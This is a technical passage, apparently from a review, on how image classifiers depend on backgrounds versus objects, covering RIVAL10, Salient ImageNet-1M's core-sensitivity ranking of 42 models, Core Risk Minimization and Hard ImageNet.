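The main comparison covers 17 models: standard and robust ResNets, a SimCLR ResNet-50, ResNet and ViT versions of CLIP, and ViT and DeiT transformers. None had been trained to predict the ten merged classes, so Moayeri and colleagues froze each network's features and trained one new linear layer on RIVAL10's training images. Any difference in the features therefore comes from the original training.

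Every model then exceeded 90% accuracy on test images without added noise, and Moayeri and colleagues consider this essentially a control for classification ability. But the remaining differences in accuracy are large enough to affect RFS. The standard ResNet-50 misclassified 0.9% of the images, the robust ResNet-50 6.2% and SimCLR 6.1%, similar to the two cases in the example above.

The test images also overlap with ImageNet's training data, as Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that this matters little because they want to find out what information the models use, not to raise accuracy. At least four-fifths of the roughly 5,300 test images must come from the training set, because RIVAL10 draws on ImageNet's training and validation images, and the validation set has only 50 images per class, or 1,000 for the 20 classes.

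Most of the networks had therefore trained on these photographs, though CLIP had trained on a different collection. A network may recognise a photograph from its training set through noise that would stop it recognising a new one, and these results can't show whether that raises or lowers RFS. When Moayeri and colleagues later used RIVAL10 as a comparison set for *Hard ImageNet*, they kept only the images from ImageNet's validation set.

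### Adversarial training

The robust ResNets had the lowest RFS of any group, far below the standard ResNets. This was unexpected because earlier researchers had found that models that rely on backgrounds tend to be easier to attack. The robust ResNets' lower ordinary accuracy probably explains part of the difference, but later tests that do not use RFS also suggest that they rely more on backgrounds.

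In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets on ImageNet-9, which Xiao and colleagues had built by pasting objects onto other backgrounds. Half the networks were trained against attacks with a limited ℓ₂ norm, like the robust models so far, and half against attacks that limit the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm). When the new background came from a random class instead of the object's own, nine of the ten ℓ₂ networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy than a standard network. One ResNet-50 with strong ℓ₂ training lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the standard version.

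In Waterbirds, the accuracy gap between birds on their usual background and birds on the wrong one was larger for all ten ℓ₂ networks and six of the ℓ∞ networks than for the standard networks. The adversarially trained networks also kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual places and positions. Under blur and similar corruptions, which leave the object on its original background, all the networks kept about the same share. ObjectNet changes the viewpoint as well as the background, so it is weaker evidence than the other two, but together the results make it unlikely that the original finding is an artefact of the RFS formula.

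*Explicit Tradeoffs* also has an explanation, worked out for a linear model with weights θ that predicts a number Y from features X. The worst an attacker with an ℓ₂ budget of ε can do is

max_(‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε) (Y − ⟨X + δ, θ⟩)² = (|Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖₂)²

The damage grows with the length of the weight vector, ‖θ‖₂. Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature always have the same value. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature, which gives a length of 1, or a weight of 0.5 on each, which gives the same prediction with a length of 0.71. Training against attacks therefore favours spreading the weight onto the spurious feature, and more so as ε grows.

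With an ℓ∞ budget, the relevant quantity is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both cases. The spurious feature therefore offers no advantage unless its values are larger than the core feature's, so a smaller weight is enough. That fits the weaker effect in the ℓ∞ networks. The proof covers only linear models in which core and spurious features are completely separate, which they are not in photographs.

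The first study found little difference in RFS between ℓ₂ budgets of 1 and 3. With five budgets, however, RFS fell as the budget rose. The robust ResNet-50 used to label Salient ImageNet had a budget of 3, so it may therefore depend on surroundings more than standard networks do. If so, some of the spurious features it supplied will matter less to standard networks.

### Contrastive training and transformers

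SimCLR had the next lowest RFS. Like CLIP, it learns by matching pairs of inputs, a method called contrastive training. Models trained this way generally had a lower RFS than supervised models, among both ResNets and transformers. However, the evidence for SimCLR is a single model with below-average accuracy, and CLIP's result could also be due to its different training data.

Among the transformers, DeiT scored much lower than ViT. DeiT was slightly more accurate at each of the three sizes tested, so accuracy does not explain the gap. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the heavily altered images used to train DeiT caused it, but ViT's larger training set could also be the reason.

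Increasing the size of a ViT's image patches from 16 × 16 to 32 × 32 pixels lowered RFS. This may be because a larger patch covers four times the area and more often contains both object and background.

With weak noise, transformers sometimes had a lower RFS than ResNets. As the noise became stronger, the transformers' RFS rose, while the ResNets' RFS stayed roughly the same. Moayeri and colleagues take this as a sign that transformers can shift their attention away from a corrupted region.

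Part of the rise in RFS could come from its formula. Suppose a model misclassifies 1% of clean images, and noise on the object always causes five times as many new errors as noise in the background. RFS is 0.25 if weak noise adds 1 and 0.2 percentage points of error, respectively, but 0.65 if strong noise adds 50 and 10 points, even though the ratio is the same. Transformers tolerate noise better than ResNets, so at weak noise levels a larger share of their errors would be ones they also make on clean images.

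### Differences between classes

To look at single photographs, Moayeri and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability that a model assigns to the correct class. With p_bg and p_fg for the two kinds of noise and p̄ for their mean, the instance-level version is

iRFS = (p_bg − p_fg) / (2·min(p̄, 1 − p̄))

They compared the distribution of iRFS in four classes for five models of similar size. On average, noise on the object did more harm than noise in the background. But for ships and birds, iRFS was often negative, meaning that background noise did more harm. The original ViT had high values in every class, while DeiT had many negative ones.

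Object size probably contributes to the differences between classes. *Hard ImageNet* points out that the finches in RIVAL10 are small, and with equal noise per pixel, a small object receives less noise in total. When the total was equal, the differences shrank slightly but did not disappear, and DeiT's results for birds looked about the same as its results for ships.

A model's average RFS therefore depends on which classes are in the test. Telling ten very different classes apart is also an easy task. Moayeri and colleagues say that a harder task could make models rely less on backgrounds, because shortcuts no longer work, or more, because they need every clue. Singla and colleagues later applied the same ratio to Salient ImageNet's core masks, called it relative core sensitivity, and used it to rank 42 models on the full set of classes.

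### Grey backgrounds

As a cross-check, Moayeri and colleagues replaced the entire background with grey. Robust ResNets and SimCLR lost the most accuracy, consistent with their low RFS. Transformers did well, which fits their high RFS under strong noise.

A large drop could mean that a network needs the background, or that the unfamiliar grey area disrupts it. The researchers therefore trained new linear layers on images with grey backgrounds. If the features still described the object, a new layer should have been able to use them. Only the transformers reached high accuracy with the new layers. In the other networks, the grey area had apparently changed the features too much for reweighting to be enough. The test therefore measures sensitivity to any large change around the object, which is broader than reliance on a cue such as water.

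Greying out a single attribute, such as a beak or the wheels, had little effect. Most models lost less than one percentage point, and the CLIP ResNets had the largest average loss of any group, about 3.5 points. The models may still use beaks, because an image of a finch with its beak greyed out still shows wings, a tail and usually a branch, and the model only has to tell the finch from nine very different classes.

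### What heatmaps miss

The other cross-check used GradCAM, a common way to display which parts of an image support a prediction. As *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes it, the method starts from the grids of feature values in a network's last convolutional layer. For class k and feature j, it measures how much the class score f_k would change with the values in the grid A_j, and averages this over the grid to get a weight:

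α_kj = average over (p, q) of ∂f_k / ∂A_j(p, q)

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the grids, with negative values set to zero:

G_k(p, q) = max(0, Σ_j α_kj A_j(p, q))

In a ResNet-50, α_kj is proportional to the final-layer weight w_kj, so the heatmap combines the activation grids of all the neural features, weighted by each feature's importance for the class.

Moayeri and colleagues kept the areas where the heatmap exceeded half its maximum value and calculated their IoU with the object mask. The average overlap was similar for all groups, whereas models with a low RFS should have had a low overlap if heatmaps showed how much a model relies on the object. Four other measures, such as the share of the heatmap's total that falls on the object, did not separate the models consistently either. Robust ResNets and DeiT had high overlap despite their low RFS, while the original ViT tended to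 score low.

A heatmap that falls on the object is therefore poor evidence that a model does not depend on the background. One likely reason is that each cell in the last layer combines information from a large part of the image. A cell over a ship can get some of its value from the surrounding water, and the heatmap will still mark the ship. Moayeri and colleagues tried only this method, and transformers' heatmaps were patchier than ResNets', so other methods might separate the models better.

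Heatmaps were more useful for finding possible cues. The researchers ranked the photographs by how much more of the heatmap fell on the object than on the background. The lowest-ranked photographs showed water and coasts around ships, and twigs, branches and bird feeders around birds, which fits the low iRFS of the two classes.

Moayeri and colleagues also used the attribute masks to check whether neural features can be reliably named from a few images. For each feature of a robust ResNet-50, they took the ten training images in a class that most activated it and compared its heatmaps with the masks. Feature 1448 matched dogs' floppy ears best. On test images of dogs with floppy ears, the average IoU was again above 0.5, and a feature for car wheels gave similar results.

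When they searched across all classes at once, the best-matching features were about as active in images without the attribute as in images with it. A feature that detects dogs' ears therefore does not detect ears in general, which supports Singla and Feizi's decision to have workers label each feature separately for each class.

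## Salient ImageNet-1M: ranking 42 models by core sensitivity

RIVAL10 covers only 20 of ImageNet's classes, and every model has to be trained on a new, easier task before the test. Singla and colleagues wanted to test models on the 1,000-class task itself. They reused Salient ImageNet's automatic masking method, extended the labels from 232 classes to all 1,000, and revised the noise test to compensate for the masks' faults. They used the resulting dataset, Salient ImageNet-1M, to rank 42 models.

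### Labels for all 1,000 classes

For the other 768 classes, 137 workers followed the same procedure as before, with five neural features per class and five votes per feature. They labelled 3,372 of the 3,840 new class-feature pairs as core and 468 as spurious. Including the earlier labels, there are 4,370 core and 630 spurious pairs. At least one feature is spurious in 357 classes, and all five are spurious in 15 of these.

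Spurious features are only slightly rarer in the 768 classes added later, where 34% of classes have at least one, compared with 40% of the first 232. The difference could have been much larger, because Singla and Feizi had picked the first 232 for their unusually high or low accuracy.

Workers also checked whether each activation map keeps marking the same thing in images that activate the feature less. For each pair, they looked at 15 heatmaps from the 260 training images with the highest activation, about a fifth of the class. Five of the 15 came from the bottom of this group and ten were a random selection from the rest. The workers confirmed the maps for 96.5% of the core features but only 86.8% of the spurious ones. (Singla and colleagues give the threshold once as a majority of the five workers and once as four out of five.)

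The earlier check went down only to the 65th image, and 95% of the spurious features passed it. The figure is probably lower here because this check went further down. Nearly all photographs in the marmot class show a marmot, but many show no mountains, and in those the heatmap for a mountain feature falls on something else.

The test set contains the 65 images that most activate each feature (226,946 in total), and the remaining 1,054,221 images form a training set. The "1M" in the name refers to the 1,096,160 core masks that the workers' check covers. Many training masks rank outside the top 260 for their feature, so nobody has checked them.

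### The revised noise test

Singla and colleagues now measure core accuracy and spurious accuracy on the same images, which are all the test images with at least one core mask. This excludes the 15 classes without a core feature and leaves 985. For each image, they merge the core masks into a single mask c, as before.

They then enlarge c to cover more of the object. One step of this dilation replaces the value of each pixel with the highest value in the 5 × 5 square around it:

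dil(c)(p, q) = max_(−2 ≤ u, v ≤ 2) c(p + u, q + v)

Each step extends a region by 2 pixels in every direction, so the 15 steps extend it by 30. The images are 224 pixels wide and one cell of the original activation grid covers 32 pixels, so the mask grows by about one cell on every side. A square of 100 × 100 pixels would grow from 20% of the image to 51%.

With c̃ for the enlarged mask, the two disturbed versions of an image are

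x_C = x + σ (z ⊙ (1 − c̃))

x_S = x + σ (z ⊙ c̃)

where z is again random noise and σ is always 0.25. Core accuracy, acc_C, is the accuracy on the images x_C, in which the object stays clean. Spurious accuracy, acc_S, is the accuracy on the images x_S. Relative core sensitivity combines them in the same way as RFS does for RIVAL10, as a share of the largest gap possible at the same average accuracy ā:

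RCS = (acc_C − acc_S) / (2·min(ā, 1 − ā))

The 630 spurious labels affect RCS only by keeping certain features out of the core mask. Everything outside the enlarged mask counts as non-core, whether or not anyone has labelled it. RCS, like RFS, therefore measures reliance on surroundings in general.

Enlarging the mask also moves some of the surroundings into the core region. A flame next to a match head or a twig under a bird's feet can fall inside it, and a model that relies on such a cue gets a higher RCS than it should. Larger core masks also receive more noise in total, and Singla and colleagues did not repeat the test with equal totals, although the RIVAL10 researchers had. Every model is tested with the same masks, so these problems probably affect the scores more than the ranking.

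Most models can be tested on Salient ImageNet-1M without modification, which is an advantage over RIVAL10. Only the self-supervised models need a new linear layer. Singla and colleagues point out that adding a new layer for RIVAL10's ten broad classes changes the weights of the neural features and may drop core features that the easier task doesn't need.

### Group averages

The individual scores in the paper's appendix give these averages:

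| Group | Models | Average RCS |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised convolutional networks | 13 | 0.46 |
| Adversarially trained ResNets | 4 | 0.38 |
| Self-supervised transformers | 4 | 0.33 |
| Self-supervised ResNets | 3 | 0.31 |
| CLIP ResNets | 2 | 0.25 |
| Supervised transformers | 14 | 0.23 |
| CLIP transformers | 2 | 0.13 |

Singla and colleagues report an average score of 0.41 for all convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers (the 20 individual transformer scores average 0.24), and conclude that transformers rely more on spurious features. A ResNet-34 scored highest, at 0.57, and CLIP's ViT-B/32 scored lowest, at 0.12. CLIP's ResNets also scored higher than its transformers, with averages of 0.25 and 0.13.

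As in RIVAL10, larger image patches go with lower scores. For the original ViT, average RCS falls from 0.29 with 16 × 16 pixel patches to 0.19 with 32 × 32 pixel patches. Singla and colleagues describe the effect of model size as small and inconsistent. This is true of most families, but the original ViT's RCS drops from 0.52 in its tiny version to 0.27 in its base version.

Clean accuracy (accuracy on undisturbed images) predicts core accuracy poorly. For example, EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 differ by only 0.4 percentage points in clean accuracy but by 9.2 points in core accuracy.

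### Self-supervised and adversarial training

Self-supervision seems to lower RCS by about 0.15 in ResNets and raise it by about 0.10 in transformers. The increase in transformers depends heavily on which supervised transformers are used for comparison. Most of the 14 supervised transformers are DeiT, ConViT and Swin models, which score about 0.20 on average. The self-supervised transformers score only 0.02 to 0.03 higher than original ViTs of the same size and patch width.

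The type of self-supervision matters too. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) compared three transformers of identical design. One was trained with supervision, one with DINO, in which a network learns to match a second network's output for altered copies of the same photograph, and one with MAE, in which a network learns to fill in missing parts of images. The researchers removed one of an image's 196 patches at a time and measured how far the model's confidence in the correct class fell. A transformer can process an image with a patch missing, so this test doesn't need noise or grey areas.

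They then divided the average effect of a patch outside the object's bounding box by the average effect of one inside it. For images that all three models classified correctly, the ratio was 0.33 for DINO, 0.54 for the supervised model and 0.61 for MAE. DINO's low ratio agrees with the RCS ranking, in which both DINO transformers score above 0.33. MAE, which is not among the 42 models, relied on surroundings slightly more than the supervised model did. The advantage is therefore limited to DINO and perhaps similar methods, rather than shared by all self-supervised models.

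Kang and colleagues also repeated the noise test with Salient ImageNet's masks on 4,375 images from 20 classes. On 60 to 80% of the images, depending on the model, noise and patch removal agreed on whether the surroundings mattered more than the object. Agreement by chance would be about 50%. The noise test is therefore not very reliable for single images, although errors in both directions can cancel out in an average over a thousand classes. Kang and colleagues suggest that imprecise masks and artefacts of the noise cause some of the disagreement.

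Adversarial training lowers the average for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 from 0.44 to 0.38. The whole decrease comes from the networks with an attack budget of 3:

| Network | Standard | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.31 |

In *Explicit Tradeoffs*, Moayeri and colleagues tested five budgets and found that RCS falls as the ℓ₂ budget rises. When models were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, RFS fell but RCS did not. They conjecture that background cues are weaker than in RIVAL10 because models must tell 1,000 similar classes apart, and that ℓ∞ training therefore no longer favours these cues.

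### The effect of clean accuracy on the ratio

A model's errors on noise-free images pull its RCS towards zero, as they do its RFS. Background noise lowers accuracy by 7.8 percentage points for ResNet-50, 7.7 for CLIP ViT-B/32 and 1.1 for DeiT-B, the largest DeiT. Their RCS scores are 0.46, 0.12 and 0.22, respectively. DeiT-B thus scores less than half as high as ResNet-50 despite losing much less accuracy, and CLIP scores about a quarter as high as ResNet-50 despite losing about the same amount.

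DeiT-B misclassifies 4.2% of the clean images, 5.4% with noise on the background and 8.4% with noise on the object. About four-fifths of its errors under background noise were present before the noise was added. The same is true of CLIP ViT-B/32, which misclassifies 26.9% of the clean images.

One way to remove the old errors is to let c be the clean accuracy and use it, instead of 100%, as the highest accuracy that a model could have under noise:

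RCS_c = (acc_C − acc_S) / (2·min(ā, c − ā))

This recalculation does not come from Singla and colleagues. It applies a different formula to the accuracies in their appendix. As long as ā is more than half of c, it compares only the losses that noise causes:

RCS_c = (loss from noise on the object − loss from background noise) / (sum of the two losses)

| Model | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS | RCS_c (recalculated) |
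|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Robust ResNet-50, ε = 1 | 91.7% | 84.6% | 56.1% | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Robust ResNet-50, ε = 3 | 82.0% | 76.9% | 56.3% | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 68.7% | 55.9% | 31.2% | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| ViT-B/16 | 88.7% | 83.5% | 71.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 95.8% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 76.6% | 69.3% | 58.9% | 0.14 | 0.42 |
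| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 73.1% | 65.4% | 55.8% | 0.12 | 0.38 |

Noise on the object lowers ResNet-50's accuracy about 4.5 times as much as noise on the background. The factor is 3.7 for DeiT-B and 2.2 for CLIP ViT-B/32. On this measure, DeiT-B is close to ResNet-50, while CLIP's transformers remain at or near the bottom of the list. ViT-S/32, an original ViT with 32-pixel patches, scores about the same as CLIP ViT-B/16.

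The recalculation mostly removes the apparent effect of adversarial training. The robust ResNet-50 with a budget of 3 has a low RCS because it makes more errors on clean images, and its recalculated score is slightly higher than the standard network's. In ResNet-18, adversarial training still lowers the score from 0.69 to 0.61. The main evidence that adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds is therefore the swapped-background tests in *Explicit Tradeoffs*.

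The new formula fails when noise raises accuracy. EfficientNet-B4 gets 87.2% right on clean images but 91.2% with background noise, and its recalculated score is about 10, although the maximum should be 1. ResNet-34, ResNeXt-50 and the wide ResNet-50 also exceed 1. Background noise might help by hiding distracting objects. Another possible explanation for EfficientNet-B4 is that the way the images were prepared lowered its accuracy, since it does worse on clean images than the much smaller EfficientNet-B0. Without these four networks, the convolutional average is 0.66 and the transformer average is 0.55, so convolutional networks still score higher on average, but by a smaller margin.

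Scores based on very small accuracy losses are also fragile. The small Swin transformer's recalculated score is 0.81, well above ResNet-50's, because background noise lowered its accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

The tiny original ViT is at the other extreme. It loses 24.3 points to background noise, more than any other model, but still has the fourth-highest RCS, 0.52. Its RCS is high because noise on the object reduces its accuracy to only 11.7%, and RCS measures how the damage is divided between object and surroundings, regardless of the total. The recalculated score is the same because ā is so low that the clean accuracy does not enter the formula.

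The test is also limited by its single noise level, σ = 0.25. This noise barely disturbs DeiT-B in either region, so the results are weak evidence of what the model would do if it lost the object or the background entirely. RIVAL10 had seven levels, and the RFS of transformers rose as the noise became stronger, so a comparison at a single weak level may put transformers at a disadvantage.

### Noise in single spurious features

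The appendix also has results for single spurious features, with noise added only within each feature's own mask. Singla and colleagues illustrate 43 of these features and give the accuracy loss for four models. Averaged over the 43 features, ResNet-50 loses 38 points, CLIP ViT-B/32 loses 37, EfficientNet-B7 loses 16, and the supervised ViT-B/32 loses 12.

These averages differ greatly from the RCS ranking, where ResNet-50 scores 0.46 and the supervised ViT-B/32 scores 0.18. ResNet-50 is much more sensitive than the ViT to noise in spurious features, but it is even more sensitive to noise on the object, and RCS depends on the comparison between the two. Core accuracy is therefore more informative than RCS for choosing a model whose predictions must survive a change of background. However, the 43 features are illustrations rather than a random sample, so their averages may not hold for all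 630.

The results vary widely between classes, so two models with the same average loss of accuracy can depend on different cues. Noise in one background feature of the three-toed sloth reduced CLIP's accuracy from 67.7% to zero, but lowered the supervised ViT-B/32's by less than 5 points. For the police van, CLIP's accuracy fell by only 3 points, while ResNet-50's fell by 45.

### The origin of the test images

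The 226,946 test images and 1,054,221 training images together make up ImageNet's entire training set of 1,281,167 images, so the supervised models had already learned the correct labels of the test images. Zero-shot CLIP had not trained on them as labelled data, and its clean accuracy is correspondingly low. Because RCS penalises errors on clean images, this difference alone gives the supervised models an advantage over CLIP.

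The recalculated score removes that advantage, but not every effect of having trained on the images. A network may need fewer clues to recognise a photograph it has trained on, and those clues could be on the object or in the background. Comparing CLIP with supervised models is therefore less reliable than comparing, say, a ResNet-50 with a DeiT.

Singla and colleagues also trained their own ResNet-50 on the dataset's training portion, so one network of this design had not been trained on the test images. It reached 74.4% clean accuracy, 52.0% core accuracy and 12.1% spurious accuracy. Its RCS is 0.62, compared with 0.46 for the ready-made ResNet-50, even though background noise lowers its accuracy by 22 points, almost three times the ready-made network's drop.

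The researchers also trained it for only 15 passes through the data, without randomly cropping or otherwise varying the images, and they had put all the photographs with the strongest features in the test set. So the difference of 0.16 can't be attributed to familiarity alone. It is about as large as the gap between convolutional networks and transformers, so how a network is trained can affect its RCS as much as its design does.

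The test images are the photographs in which a robust ResNet-50's features were strongest, so the test probably also favours networks that have learned similar features. Accuracies that Moayeri and colleagues report in *Explicit Tradeoffs* provide a check. A standard ResNet-18 classifies 69.8% of ImageNet's ordinary test images correctly, compared with 62.3% for a robust one with a budget of 1. On the clean images of Salient ImageNet-1M, the robust network is slightly ahead, with 86.4% to 85.4%.

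The selection is the most likely reason for this reversal. It matters for RCS because higher clean accuracy tends to raise the score, and it may explain why adversarial training with a budget of 1 seems to do no harm. It also means most test images show a prominent core feature. Hard cases, such as an animal half hidden in grass, are probably underrepresented, although a model is more likely to need the surroundings in those cases.

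The same robust network supplied the masks. If a standard network recognises an animal by its tail but none of the robust network's core features responds to tails, the tail may lie outside the enlarged mask. Noise on the tail then lowers core accuracy, and the standard network appears to rely on the background. Enlarging the mask reduces this error only for parts close to it.

### Possible explanations

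Singla and colleagues offer explanations for the ranking, but stress that they are conjectures that need detailed experiments.

They first suggest that transformers lack a suitable inductive bias, meaning assumptions built into the design. ResNets build up from local patterns, which may favour compact objects, whereas a transformer's design does less to make it treat an object as a unit. This would fit the results for CLIP, where transformers score lower than ResNets, but not those for the self-supervised models, where the two score about the same.

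Singla and colleagues therefore also consider data augmentation, which means altering training images to make them more varied. DeiT, ConViT and Swin all use heavy augmentation, and some alterations may cover or distort the object, so the network has to learn from what is left. The RCS scores fit this idea, since the nine models in these families average 0.20 and the five original ViTs average 0.30. With the recalculated score, the order reverses, and the nine models average 0.62 and the ViTs 0.49. Heavy augmentation does seem to make models more tolerant of noise, but whether it seems to make them rely more on backgrounds depends on which formula is used.

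For CLIP, they suspect that the text prompts add another source of spurious cues. A caption that mentions a sloth may also mention a tree, so the text vector for "sloth" could contain something of both. The low scores of CLIP's ResNets are consistent with this, but equally consistent with an effect of CLIP's training data. Testing the same CLIP features with a trained linear layer in place of the prompts would help separate the two explanations, but the ranking does not include such a test.

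### When spurious features help and when they hurt

Singla and colleagues also examined, without any noise, how often spurious features help and how often they hurt. They looked directly at the activations of a robust ResNet-50. For each class k, they compared two groups of images that the network had assigned to the class: those that really belong to it and those that don't. Let C_k be the average activation of the class's core features in a group. The relative difference is

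ΔC_k = (C_k(wrong) − C_k(right)) / max(C_k(wrong), C_k(right))

and ΔS_k is the same quantity for the spurious features. If ΔS_k is positive and ΔC_k negative, the wrongly assigned images have less of the object's own features than real members of the class and more of the spurious ones. The spurious features have then probably caused the errors. With the signs the other way round, the core features point to the wrong images, and the spurious features help to tell them apart.

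Among 324 classes with both core and spurious features, the spurious features hurt in 84 and helped in 17. In the other 223, the core and spurious differences did not have opposite signs, so the comparison is inconclusive.

The same pattern of activations led the network to recognise the matchstick correctly and to mistake the fireboat for an airship. In the matchstick photograph, the core features are far weaker than is typical for the class, and the flame feature is much stronger. In the fireboat photograph, the core features of "airship" are weak, as they should be, but a spurious feature of that class is strong.

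The ratio of 84 to 17 partly follows from how the groups are formed. The analysis includes only images that the network assigned to the class, which requires a high class score. When the object is absent, that score usually has to come from something other than the object's core features. The method is also unlikely to detect cases like the matchstick, where a cue makes the prediction correct in a few photographs, because it averages over all correctly assigned images. The analysis is good evidence that spurious features cause errors in many classes, but it does not measure how often they help. Singla and colleagues warn that removing spurious features completely could have unintended effects.

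### Core Risk Minimization

With core masks for a million training images, it is also possible to train a network to rely less on the surroundings. Singla and colleagues call their approach Core Risk Minimization (CoRM). It minimises the average loss on images with noise outside the core region:

min_θ E_(x,c,y) [ E_z ℓ(f_θ(x + z ⊙ (1 − c)), y) ]

Here c is the undilated core mask, z is noise with standard deviation σ, f_θ(x) is the network's output and ℓ is the loss. If an image has no mask, c is 1 everywhere, so no noise is added and the formula reduces to ordinary training. This is deliberate, because a network should still be able to use the flame when the match isn't visible.

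Averaging over all possible noise would be too expensive, so Singla and colleagues tried two approximations. One draws a single noise pattern for each image. Adding noise every time made the network worse on clean images, so they left it out of a random half of the batches. The other, saliency regularization, adds a penalty for sensitivity to pixels outside the core region:

L_sal = ‖(1 − c) ⊙ ∇_x ℓ(f_θ(x), y)‖²

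The gradient ∇_x ℓ measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the loss. The results, averaged over four training runs, are as follows:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% | 0.62 |
| Noise outside the core region | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% | 0.69 |
| Saliency regularization | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% | 0.63 |
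| Both | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% | 0.76 |

The combination raises core accuracy by almost 12 points without reducing clean accuracy. Some of this gain is expected, because the test uses the same kind of noise as the training, in roughly the same regions. General tolerance of noise cannot explain all of it, because that would also have raised spurious accuracy, which fell.

But the network could have learned a different shortcut, which is to ignore noisy areas, because noise during training always covered the region that didn't matter. It would then do better with noise in the background and worse with noise on the object, even if it used clean backgrounds as much as before. A test on real photographs with unusual backgrounds could distinguish this shortcut from a real change in what the network relies on.

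More recent work avoids noise and needs far fewer masks. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) train a small network to separate objects from backgrounds. They then fill the holes the objects leave and paste each object onto other backgrounds. For Waterbirds, 287 images with rough labels for each patch were enough to train the network.

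Roder and Schweighofer then removed every training image of a bird on the "wrong" background. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training classified 33.4% of the images correctly in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, while one trained with swapped backgrounds reached 92.2%. Zero-shot CLIP, included for comparison, scored 31.5% in its worst combination and 60.0% overall.

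## Hard ImageNet: classes whose strongest learned features are all spurious

The ranking of 42 models left out 15 ImageNet classes because Salient ImageNet-1M has no core masks for them. For each of these classes, workers had judged all five neural features they inspected to be spurious, so no activation map marked the object. For *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri and colleagues paid people to outline the objects by hand, then tested how well ordinary networks recognise the classes when the object is missing or disturbed.

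### The 15 classes

Seven of the classes come from sport: balance beam, baseball player, dog sled, gymnastic horizontal bar, hockey puck, ski and volleyball. Snorkel and swimming cap are used in water, and miniskirt, seat belt and sunglasses are other things people wear. The remaining classes are howler monkey, patio and keyboard space bar.

The five features for "dog sled" respond to trees, dogs and dogs in snow, but none responds to the sled. Those for "patio" respond to a house, its windows and window jambs, furniture and patio chairs. Calling some of these features spurious is debatable, since one could reasonably count the chairs as part of the patio.

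Moayeri and colleagues claim only that these classes have strong spurious cues and that studying them can help explain why networks rely on surroundings. They do not claim that these cues are the strongest in ImageNet, or that networks recognise all other classes by the object. This caution is justified because the selection depends on just five of one robust network's 2,048 features for each class. For the class "ski", a sixth feature might respond to the skis themselves. More than 300 other classes also have at least one spurious feature among their five, including "drake", where a standard ResNet-50 relied heavily on the water.

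The selection did not determine the results in advance, because it used the robust network and the tests used other networks. If a standard ResNet-50 had learned to recognise skis by their shape, its accuracy would fall sharply when the skis were removed, even though the robust network relied on the snow.

### Drawing the masks

Hard ImageNet has 19,097 training images and 750 validation images (50 per class), and it keeps ImageNet's original split. About 50 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers drew the masks over two weeks. To qualify, they had to outline one object from each class and reach an IoU of at least 0.65 with the reference masks. This threshold is lower than the 0.7 required for RIVAL10 but higher than the 0.5 used to count a detection as correct in the Pascal VOC object detection contest.

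Workers who passed received the answers to the test and tips on common mistakes. Hidden checks then made up 10% of the validation tasks and 5% of the training tasks. The average IoU on these checks was 0.76. Moayeri and colleagues removed workers who did very badly, and had those workers' masks redrawn.

Each validation image has five masks, and a pixel counts as part of the object if most of the five include it. Nearly all the individual masks agree closely with this combined mask, but a few hardly overlap with it. Used alone, one of those few would have made the test invalid for its image, because greying out the wrong area leaves the object in place. The training images have only one mask each, so errors are more likely there.

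The 22,847 masks cost about $4,600 at 20 cents each, before bonuses and redrawing. Outlining the objects in all 1.28 million ImageNet training images at the same rate would cost about $256,000, which is why automatic masks are appealing despite their faults.

### Removing the object

Moayeri and colleagues removed the objects in three ways. The first replaced the object's pixels with mid-grey, which leaves a silhouette, so a grey pair of sunglasses on a face is still easy to recognise. The second greyed out the whole bounding box, the rectangle around the object, to remove its shape as well. The third filled the box with a neighbouring piece of background, repeated where it was too small. If a photograph shows several skis, each has its own box, which preserves more of the scene.

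The comparison set, RIVAL20, consists of the RIVAL10 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, with their 20 original class labels. The main networks were a ResNet-50 and a small DeiT of roughly equal size. Without retraining, the DeiT still predicted the removed object's class in more than half of the Hard ImageNet photographs under all three kinds of removal.

Four further networks were also tested without retraining. Swin and ConViT are transformers, and DenseNet-161 and VGG16 are convolutional networks. The table gives their accuracy in per cent:

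| Network | Test images | Intact | Object grey | Box grey | Box filled with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | Hard ImageNet | 80.6 | 61.2 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| Swin | RIVAL20 | 87.0 | 30.1 | 25.2 | 18.5 |
| ConViT | Hard ImageNet | 79.9 | 60.1 | 60.0 | 55.9 |
| ConViT | RIVAL20 | 85.7 | 21.6 | 25.3 | 16.7 |
| DenseNet-161 | Hard ImageNet | 57.7 | 37.1 | 30.1 | 29.7 |
| DenseNet-161 | RIVAL20 | 78.7 | 7.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
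| VGG16 | Hard ImageNet | 71.8 | 46.6 | 41.4 | 42.9 |
| VGG16 | RIVAL20 | 76.7 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

With the object greyed out, the four networks keep 64 to 76% of their accuracy on Hard ImageNet, but only 9 to 35% on RIVAL20. Removing the object's silhouette as well changes the transformers' accuracy on Hard ImageNet little, so they can't be relying much on the silhouette.

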